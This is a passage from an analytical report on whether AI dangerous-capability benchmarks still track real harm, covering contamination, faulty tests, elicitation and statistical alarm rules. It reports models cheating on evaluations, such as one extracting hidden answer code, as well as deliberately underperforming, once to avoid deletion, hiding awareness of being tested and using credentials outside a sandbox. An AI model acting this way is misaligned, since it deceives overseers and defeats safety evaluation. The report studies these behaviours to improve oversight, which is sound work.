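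Evaluators can estimate the properties of easy and medium items from the answers of hundreds of weaker open models, then apply those estimates to frontier models. This method provides little information about the hardest items, which are the ones that still separate frontier models, because nearly all the weaker models fail them.

Another obstacle is that outsiders cannot check for item drift if developers publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing the individual results. Ho and Berg suggest that developers may keep biology evaluations opaque partly to avoid spreading dangerous information. Developers could still release a table showing which questions a model answered correctly, with each question identified only by a number and a broad topic.

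### What an audit of MMLU found

Item difficulty estimates can be much more precise for a general benchmark. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated difficulty from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to 14,042 MMLU questions. Estimates from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.99. However, the models come from only 50 combinations of base family and size, so each half contains close relatives of models in the other. The estimates are therefore precise for these families, but different items might be hard for a new family.

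There is some evidence that item difficulties shift between generations of models. Difficulties estimated from 99 early models correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from 606 more recent ones, whereas noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.97. About a quarter of the real variation in difficulty was therefore not shared by the two generations. Guessing may explain part of the difference, because many early models were weak and the two-parameter formula does not account for lucky guesses.

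Paquin and Jain also compared three model families with Llama models of similar ability. Between 30% and 45% of items showed differential functioning large enough to flag. Yet the models' abilities on science and non-science questions were correlated at 0.965, so a large share of items can shift without much effect on the overall ranking. A similar shift in a third of a biology benchmark's items would not by itself be reason for alarm. The analyst would need to know the usual rate for that benchmark and check whether the shifted items share a topic or all favour the newer models.

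The paper's main conclusion, that MMLU chiefly measures factual recall, has weaker support. The text features it uses to measure a question's complexity explain less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. The paper also reports that 22% of the top 50 models by total score fall out of the top 50 on science questions. Random sets of questions of the same size would displace 14%, and the difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.086).

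Wrong answer keys are a more practical problem. Of the 5,984 questions that other researchers had rechecked, 374 were faulty, and these were much harder on average than the rest. A question with a wrong key looks very difficult, so analysts should check the hardest items by hand before treating them as a measure of advanced skill.

### RAND's analysis of biology benchmarks

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to tests of biological skills that have both beneficial and harmful uses. The RAND team wanted to learn what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities, and used a taxonomy of the tasks to interpret the estimates. Many tasks no longer provided useful information, but a group of them still separated the models. Recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world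 risks".

These results suggest that total scores now understate progress. In an invented example, models get 99% of 160 easy tasks right, and their success on 40 difficult ones rises from 30% to 60%. The total rises 6 points, from 85% to 91%, and a slope of 0.38 predicts just 2.3 points more uplift. If uplift depends mainly on the difficult tasks, where success doubled, this prediction could be far too low. A baseline using estimated ability, or the score on the informative tasks alone, would be less likely to give false reassurance.

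However, gains are concentrated in difficult tasks partly because models already succeed at most easy ones. If a model's ability rises from 1 to 2, its chance of success on an item with a difficulty of −1 rises from 95% to 99%, while its chance on an item with a difficulty of 1.5 rises from 32% to 68%. General improvement would therefore produce the same pattern even if developers had not targeted risky skills. To show that those skills are advancing faster, analysts would have to compare the risk-relevant tasks with equally difficult tasks unrelated to weapons.

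The difficult tasks are only theorized to be relevant to an attack. A taxonomy can explain why they should be, but only an anchor study can show that models that pass them give people more help. Once there are enough trials, the best test will be whether scores on these tasks predict uplift better than total scores do. Until then, researchers looking for SecureBio's "correlates of uplift" could start with these tasks and check existing trial transcripts to see whether novices got stuck on the problems they cover.

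## Finding out whether the alarm is real and what caused it

A large residual, a changed ranking or a cluster of surprising answers shows that something has changed, but rarely shows the cause. It could be a bug in the marking software, or a new kind of model that helps attackers more than its score suggests. Analysts should check the cheap and common causes first, partly to save money but mainly because an unnoticed marking error can produce the same signals as any other cause. The table lists the checks in a sensible order. Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data.

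| Cause | Residual | Rankings | Items | Check that separates it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in scoring or data | Either sign, often from the date of a software change | Models with unusual answer formats move most | Unreadable answers, or failures on faulty questions | Mark stored answers again and read a sample | Either |
| Weak or mismatched elicitation | Positive if attackers have a better set-up than testers | Order depends on tools and computing budget | Failures on long or tool-dependent items | Rerun old and new models with the same strong set-up | Mostly false reassurance |
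| Contamination or training aimed at the test | Negative | Model rises on this test but not on similar ones | Success on very hard or faulty items | Reword the questions, then write new ones in another format | False alarm |
| Refusals or deliberate underperformance | Positive, unless the model also holds back in the anchor | Model falls only on dangerous topics | Failures on easy items as well as hard ones | Test a version that does not refuse, or retrain the model on similar tasks | False reassurance |
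| Real change in how capability relates to harm | Either sign, and survives every correction | Benchmarks may still agree with one another | Often nothing unusual | Repeat the anchor with an old model as a bridge | Either |

Several causes can operate at once and partly cancel each other out. An analyst who finds one fault should correct it and recalculate the residual before deciding that the alarm is resolved.

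### Faulty tests and changed software

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems, and a model cannot see the tests that grade its fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not ask for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

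The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because models often failed them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Faulty tests can therefore create a hidden ceiling that makes strong models look weaker and more alike than they are. This can be falsely reassuring, which matters because OpenAI was using progress in these skills as part of its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities.

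New software can also change how models rank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports scores from an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test. The update lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, probably correctly. But Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the new version, so an analyst who compared it with Opus 5's old score would conclude that it scored 0.01 lower, when on the same version it scored 0.03 higher.

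Marking rules can be both too strict and too lenient on the same test. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can evade DNA synthesis screening, because its automatic marking may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically.

### Three estimates for one model

When a model succeeds at a task by cheating, evaluators have to decide how to count the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate a 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

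| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task properly. Counting it as success gives credit for a shortcut. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The model's rank also depends on how cheating is scored. At 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

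METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. This is a reasonable judgement, but it depends on the trend and the other benchmarks still holding, so it could not reveal a break in them. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

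It is unclear whether cheating on a hacking test should count as failure. A real attacker ignores rules, and finding hidden files takes some skill, but a real target may not have the same weakness as the test environment. Evaluators should publish the result under all three scoring rules.

Cheating is common enough to justify a routine check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its hacking tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and says GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. Asking the models about their cheating did not work well, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

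### Differences in elicitation

If the marking is sound, the next possibility is that testers drew more ability out of some models than others. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026. A model tested that March could therefore score higher than one tested in January without being more capable.

The benchmark and the anchor may also test different versions of a model. Participants in Anthropic's biology exercises generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the usual safeguards, while some automated tests used the final model. Reviewers found that the model gave overly optimistic plans and guessed at figures, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version. If so, the exercises could understate how much the final model would help someone who got past its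 safeguards.

### Signs of contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it. Contamination may not explain all 31 solutions, but the tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

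OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or specific details of the problem text. This is strong evidence that the models had seen that material before, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points this exposure added to any score. The audit therefore does not fully support OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvement. When METR had project maintainers review code written by models up to late 2025, approval also rose, though more slowly than the automated score.

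Questions with wrong answer keys are useful for detecting leaks. A capable model that hasn't seen such a question before should answer it correctly and be marked wrong. If it gives the key's wrong answer instead, it has probably seen the key. Analysts could keep a few of these questions in a private file and leave them out of the score.

Rewording the questions exposes memorized text but not training aimed at the style of the test. A model drilled on thousands of similar multiple-choice questions will also do well on reworded ones. To detect this, analysts need to change the format, for example by asking the model to diagnose a failed experiment from a laboratory notebook.

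### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Refusals are fairly easy to count. Anthropic found that refusals lowered results in its expert exercises, uplift trials and some automated biology tests, so it took several of those scores from the helpful-only version of the model. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to identify. A model may sandbag because it recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. The trend since then is unclear. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that this later model mentioned being tested more often than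 other recent models by one measure and less often by another.

A model can recognize a test without deliberately failing it. Most of the evidence on deliberate underperformance comes from models that researchers told to underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to hit a chosen accuracy on MMLU, and those better at following instructions were more susceptible. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarizes a similar AISI finding that models can sometimes underperform when prompted. IAPS describes a spontaneous case, in which a model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

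Sandbagging appears to be uncommon in tests of dangerous skills. Anthropic used a model to grade 500 transcripts from biology tests of Mythos 5.1 and 300 from hacking tests, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. If the grader caught every case, finding none in the 500 biology transcripts puts the true rate in those tests below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

That condition is doubtful. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objects that an earlier audit of this kind relies on the model stating its intention in its visible reasoning. Anthropic's own work on the internal activity of an early Mythos 5.1 snapshot supports the objection. It found cases where the model seemed to regard a conversation as a test but never said so.

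The pattern of a model's answers can also suggest that it is underperforming on purpose. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer by luck is about 1 in 7,300, so a score that low suggests that the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same principle to detect patients who feign memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) studies those position patterns and notes that they may not reveal deliberate underperformance by a more sophisticated model.

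The better check is to try to recover the missing ability by retraining the model on similar tasks. Retraining should raise the score somewhat even if the model lacked the ability, but a sudden jump to a much higher score suggests that the ability was already there. This check matters even when no residual has raised an alarm, because a model that scores below its ability on both the benchmark and the anchor can produce a residual near zero.

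### Evidence for a real change

If the residual remains after all these checks, the relationship between capability and harm may have changed. Ruling out other causes is weak evidence of this on its own, because the analyst may have missed a fault. The case is stronger if other models trained in the same way have similar residuals, if a bridge model gets the same result in the new trial as it did in the old one, and if transcripts show the new model helping with a step the benchmark omits. No published case appears to meet this standard.

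Mythos 5.1 is a rough example of an unchanged relationship between benchmark score and uplift. It scored about the same as Mythos 5 on the virology test, and the biology experts who had tried both models rated its uplift as equal or lower. These ratings are the opinions of a small panel, so they could not rule out a moderate change.

### A score that jumps while the anchor stays flat

Suppose a developer's old model scores 60% on a 200-question biology benchmark and its new one scores 80%. In a small trial, 15 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task with the old model, and 15 of 50 with the new one. The benchmark seems to have started overstating harm potential.

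The analyst should start by working out what difference the trial could have detected. At the earlier baseline's slope of 0.38, a 20-point rise in score predicts 7.6 points more uplift. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −18 to +18 points, which includes 7.6, so the result is consistent with the baseline. The trial would need about 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.6-point difference. The rise in score is about 4.5 standard errors, too large to be luck, so it is better to investigate the score first.

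| Test | Result (old model, new model) | What a different result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Mark both models' stored answers with the same software | 62%, 80% | Equal scores would mean a marking fault caused the jump. |
| Rerun both with the same tools and computing budget | 66%, 80% | Equal scores would mean the new model had only had better elicitation. |
| Reword all 200 questions | 65%, 69% | If the new model kept its lead, memorized wording would be unlikely, and questions in a new format should come next. |
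| Look for refusals in the trial's chats, and put the same requests to a helpful-only version | New model refused 1% of requests; helpful-only answers were no better | Many refusals or much better answers would mean the trial understated the new model, and the high score could be right. |
| Run a large trial with both models | Not run | If the 14-point lead had survived the other tests, equal uplift would support a real change, and about 5 points more uplift would support the old baseline. |

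Marking accounts for 2 points of the original 20-point gap, elicitation for 4 and the wording of the questions for 10. The new model got 26 questions right only in their original wording and 4 right only in the new wording. If wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 17,000 trials. The old model lost only one point on the reworded questions, so they are not much harder.

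Contamination was the largest cause, accounting for half of the jump, and the score gave a false alarm about the new model. The small trial adds little support for this conclusion, because a flat result would have been nearly as likely if the new model really had added 7.6 points. The remaining 4-point lead predicts about 1.5 points more uplift, far too little for a trial this small to detect.

The analyst cannot put the new model's 69% into the old baseline, because the other models' scores came from the original questions and weaker tools. The analyst first has to retest those models under the same conditions as the new one before using the baseline to predict uplift again.

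## Combining the signals and deciding what the benchmark can still support

Even after checking for marking errors, poor elicitation and contamination, an analyst will often be unsure whether a benchmark tracks harm potential. The developer still has to decide about the release, and that decision depends on how much weight each signal deserves. Patterns among benchmarks deserve less weight than they might seem to.

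### A skill that no benchmark measures

In an earlier example, training a model to coach novices through practical work added 9 points of uplift that the benchmark missed. Suppose every other benchmark also measures only general ability:

benchmark score = loading × general ability + error.

The correlations among benchmarks depend only on each benchmark's loading, the errors and how much the models vary in general ability. Because coaching skill is not in the equation, a developer could improve a model's coaching skill without changing any score, correlation or component. Testing more models or adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not reveal the improvement.

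Benchmarks can also diverge from each other while the baseline relationship between scores and harm potential still holds. If some developers train their models on the format of one virology exam, that exam will stop ranking models in the same order as a second one. An analyst using the second exam as a proxy would see a warning, even though the baseline relationship would still predict trial results correctly.

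Barnett and Thiergart raise a related problem of timing. Developers hope to see precursor capabilities, milder skills that appear before the dangerous ones, but a third factor, such as a new training method, could produce both at the same time. The benchmark would then track harm potential without giving advance warning. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough tests of a finished model could catch a sudden danger of misuse before release.

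Despite these objections, benchmark signals can help a developer decide when to pay for an anchor study, because they are cheap and available early. How much they help depends on how many breakdowns are visible in the scores. Suppose half are, and a rank-agreement check raises an alarm for 80% of those. Suppose it also raises an alarm for 20% of the other breakdowns and 20% of sound proxies. The check then raises an alarm for 50% of all breakdowns, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5, meaning that an alarm is 2.5 times as likely if the proxy has broken down as if it is sound.

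If the probability of a breakdown was 10% beforehand, the alarm raises it to 22%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 6.5%. Even a check that caught every visible breakdown and never raised a false alarm could lower it only to about 5%, because it would miss the hidden half. Agreement among benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of safety. But a developer that can run only one trial would be more than three times as likely to find a breakdown in a model with an alarm as in one without. It should still test some models without alarms, since most hidden breakdowns will be among them.

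### Adding an anchor result

To combine evidence, the analyst converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, and converts the result back to a probability. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. In this invented example, a later anchor study finds a large positive residual with a likelihood ratio of 8.

| Evidence | Odds of a breakdown | Probability |
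|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.11 | 10% |
| Rank-agreement alarm | 0.11 × 2.5 = 0.28 | 22% |
| Rank-agreement alarm, then anchor residual | 0.28 × 8 = 2.2 | 69% |
| No alarm, then the same anchor residual | 0.11 × 0.625 × 8 = 0.56 | 36% |

The anchor changes the probability much more than the benchmarks do, but a ratio of 8 requires a fairly large residual. In a trial with the combined standard error of 4.3 points used earlier, a residual of 8.8 points gives a ratio of about 8 if "breakdown" means a drift of 8.8 points, which is the definition that gives the highest ratio. Defining breakdown as a drift of 5 points would lower the ratio to 5.5 and the final probability to 60%, so the analyst has to choose the definition before seeing the result.

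A reassuring trial would also lower the probability of drift. If the residual were zero, the 22% probability after the alarm would fall to about 3% for a drift of 8.8 points, but only to about 12% for a drift of 5 points, because the trial has too little power to rule out the smaller change.

The starting probability is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has a record of how often such proxies break down, so 10% is a guess. The same two signals would raise a starting probability of 2% to 29%, and one of 30% to 90%. An analyst should report a range like this instead of a single figure.

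The alarm and the residual are also not fully independent, because both use the new model's benchmark score. A score that is low by chance could put the model out of order and also make its trial result look higher than predicted. Rerunning the benchmark before calculating the residual removes most of this dependence.

### Two alarms from one table of scores

Suppose a check of the factor structure also raises an alarm, again with a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 6.25, which would raise the probability from 10% to 41% before any anchor study.

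This would be correct only if the two alarms were independent among sound proxies and also among broken ones. But both checks use the same table of scores, so one bad entry can trigger both. The incorrect GPQA scores in Amin's data, for example, weakened the correlation between the two benchmarks, and they would also have lowered GPQA's loading on a general factor.

| | Per 100 breakdowns | Per 100 sound proxies | Likelihood ratio |
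|---|---|---|---|
| Rank alarm | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Factor alarm | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Both, if independent | 25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Both, if they usually occur together | 45 | 16 | 2.8 |

With the counts in the last row, the second alarm raises the probability only from 22% to 24%. An analyst can estimate such counts by simulating many score tables with realistic errors, adding a deliberate break to some, and running both checks on each. A simpler and safer method is to treat every alarm from one table as a single signal, using the likelihood ratio of a check chosen in advance. Item-level alarms from the same test runs belong to that signal too. An outside team that retested the models with its own software and new questions would provide more independent evidence.

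### From a probability to a decision

By the rule given earlier, if false reassurance is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile above a probability of about 1%. The starting probability of 10% is well above that, and so is the 6.5% that remains when no alarm occurs. The least burdensome precautions should therefore always be in place, and alarms are useful mainly for deciding when to take more burdensome steps.

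A response is worthwhile when the probability of a breakdown exceeds the cost of the response divided by the loss the response would avoid. The figures below are invented and use a scale on which the average loss from an undetected breakdown is 100.

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the proxy has broken down | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider safety margin | 1 | 25 | 4% |
| Early anchor study | 6 | 40 | 15% |
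| Replacement benchmark | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Relying on safeguards instead of inability | 35 | 70 | 50% |

In the example, the developer would keep a wider margin from the start, commission the anchor study after the rank alarm (22%), and take the other two steps after the residual (69%). The benefits of these responses overlap, so a developer that already has strong safeguards would gain less from the others. The loss figures also have to account for breakdowns that do no harm, such as one in a model far below the tolerated uplift.

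Developers pay for the precautions, while most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people. Developers are therefore likely to underestimate the loss and set the minimum probability too high. I think regulators or outside reviewers should help choose these figures, and developers should publish them before testing the model.

### What each response involves

Widening the safety margin means lowering the highest acceptable score. In the five-model example, each additional point of score predicts 0.38 more points of uplift, so allowing for 5 uplift points of undetected drift lowers the cut-off by about 13 points. The change takes effect immediately, but a larger number of harmless models will fail.

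A developer can also widen the margin in its safeguards, though this blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic temporarily widened the margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, while it worked to reduce false positives in its filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the company judged correctly, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

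An early anchor study is the only response that produces a new residual. It may take months, so the wider margin should stay in place until the result arrives.

A replacement benchmark makes sense when the old one is saturated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes several being developed in mid-2026. In late June, Irregular released one that tests whether models can run code on a remote machine, gain extra privileges and reach a restricted network. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He wants new tests to measure how much effort and money an attack takes, which would still distinguish between models that can all complete the attack.

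A new benchmark has no baseline relationship to the anchor results, so the developer has to run it on the older models that already have those results, using the same tools and computing budget, and then fit a new line. If those models are no longer available, the developer must wait for new anchor results. Until then, a low score on the new benchmark is no more reassuring than a low score on the one it replaced.

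The last response is to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, rather than that the model cannot do the dangerous task. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of the safety organization Redwood Research told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Chan thought the field was not at all ready to rely on safeguards instead, because tests of them were rudimentary and had no common standard.

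Some developers now depend on that alternative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organizations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes a combination of alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking and monitoring.

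Safeguards also have to be measured by proxy. Axios reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark that measures what a jailbreak lets someone achieve. Measuring this is better than recording only whether a jailbreak is possible, but the benchmark's scores could also stop tracking what real attackers manage to do.

Tests of a model's own behaviour have a further weakness, which is that the model may recognize that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But the 5.2 models also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested,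 so the lower rate could reflect a real improvement or a better ability to recognize tests. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict, and it also uses internal transcripts, outside testers and research on the model's internal workings.

Safeguards are much less useful for open-weight models because users can remove them. If a developer can no longer defend an inability argument for such a model, its main options are to delay the release or keep the weights private.

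### If the alarm never stops

One objection to this approach is that frequent false alarms would make the rule useless, because staff would soon learn to explain alarms away. Anthropic released five new models in the ten weeks to 9 November 2026. Even at one release a month, a check with a 20% false alarm rate would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms a year, and at least one in 93% of years.

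The developer could use a stricter check. Suppose it lowers the false alarm rate to 5% but detects only 50% of visible breakdowns instead of 80%. False alarms would fall to 0.6 a year, and each alarm would raise the estimated probability of a breakdown from 10% to 38%, rather than to 22%. But the check would catch only about 28% of all breakdowns, down from 50%. Using both levels seems better, with the developer only rerunning the benchmark after an alarm at the looser level and running an anchor study after one at the stricter level.

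Alarms may also go off constantly because they are correct. If every new model is near the ceiling or departs from the old ranking, raising the alarm threshold would only hide that the benchmark can no longer support an inability argument. The developer should then stop using the benchmark for that argument, but could still use it to screen weaker models, provided that low scores still go with low uplift.

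The objection is strongest against the 1% threshold, because a rule that always recommends precautions doesn't help users decide which model needs the most attention. They would have to rank models by probability and spend most of their limited trial budget in that order, starting with the highest.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI has acted on incomplete evidence several times. In 2025, it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It made the same choice for the thinking version of GPT-5. By July 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was treating the whole GPT-5.6 family as High in both biology and hacking, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest version.

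These decisions are consistent with a low probability threshold for taking precautions, although OpenAI does not state one. They also make drift less important at the High level, because once a model has the High safeguards, the case for its safety there does not depend on a low score. The argument that the model lacks dangerous capability then applies to the next level, Critical.

OpenAI initially thought that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that, after more evaluations, the company believed Astra met that threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was sensible to give the warning before the evidence was complete.

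OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and initially released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 were previously unknown. If that is right, no one needs a proxy benchmark to show that the model can find and exploit flaws in real software.

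### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which require rare expertise. Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and gives them matching safeguards, so its argument that the models lack dangerous capabilities now applies only to CB-2.

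Anthropic often argues that a model is below the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with other models. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic (2026) then judged Sonnet 5.5 to be below the threshold because it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. It ran only automated tests of the relevant skills on the smaller Haiku 5.5, and cleared it because it ranked below models that had not reached CB-2.

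This is a reasonable way to save money on weaker models, but it depends on the tests ranking models by harm potential. Anthropic reports one exception, in which Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the exception may not matter. The published rankings are also somewhat inconsistent. Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5 rates its skill in this area as similar to or below that of Opus 5, but the summary for Haiku 5.5 implies that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. The order matters because Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower biology safeguards than Opus 5.5.

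MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic relies more on human-run evaluations for its strongest models. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task from May 2026. Anthropic had already turned to human judgement to assess AI research ability, where Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the automated tests that had ruled out a higher risk level for earlier models. It surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level colleague.

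Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows why a stated alarm rule would help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a baseline, nobody can say whether either result was surprising. thezvi agrees that the model is below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic does not say what score would have changed its mind.

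The threshold can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Analysts who compare verdicts from before and after such an update need to check that both use the same standard.

Anthropic does set a numerical threshold for AI research, a twofold acceleration in progress. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 for a later internal model, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits reached 2 or more. He argues that Anthropic therefore could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An outsider can use these numbers to dispute the decision, which is much harder to do for CB-2.

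### Whether developers publish a test of drift

No developer appears to publish a statistical test of whether its proxy benchmarks still track harm potential, though one may have gone unnoticed in the many long documents developers issue. The closest example is probably Anthropic's finding, quoted by thezvi, that a change of slope now fits its capability index better than a one-time jump. But this finding describes how the index changes over time, not how its scores relate to uplift.

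Anthropic may already have some of the data for such a test. The table of contents of its Mythos Preview system card lists both virology uplift trials and automated biology tests. Two models measured on both would define a line, and a third, tested the same way, would provide the first residual. The policy under which Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview puts less emphasis on strict capability thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*. That allows for more kinds of evidence but makes it more important to record beforehand which results would count as an alarm.
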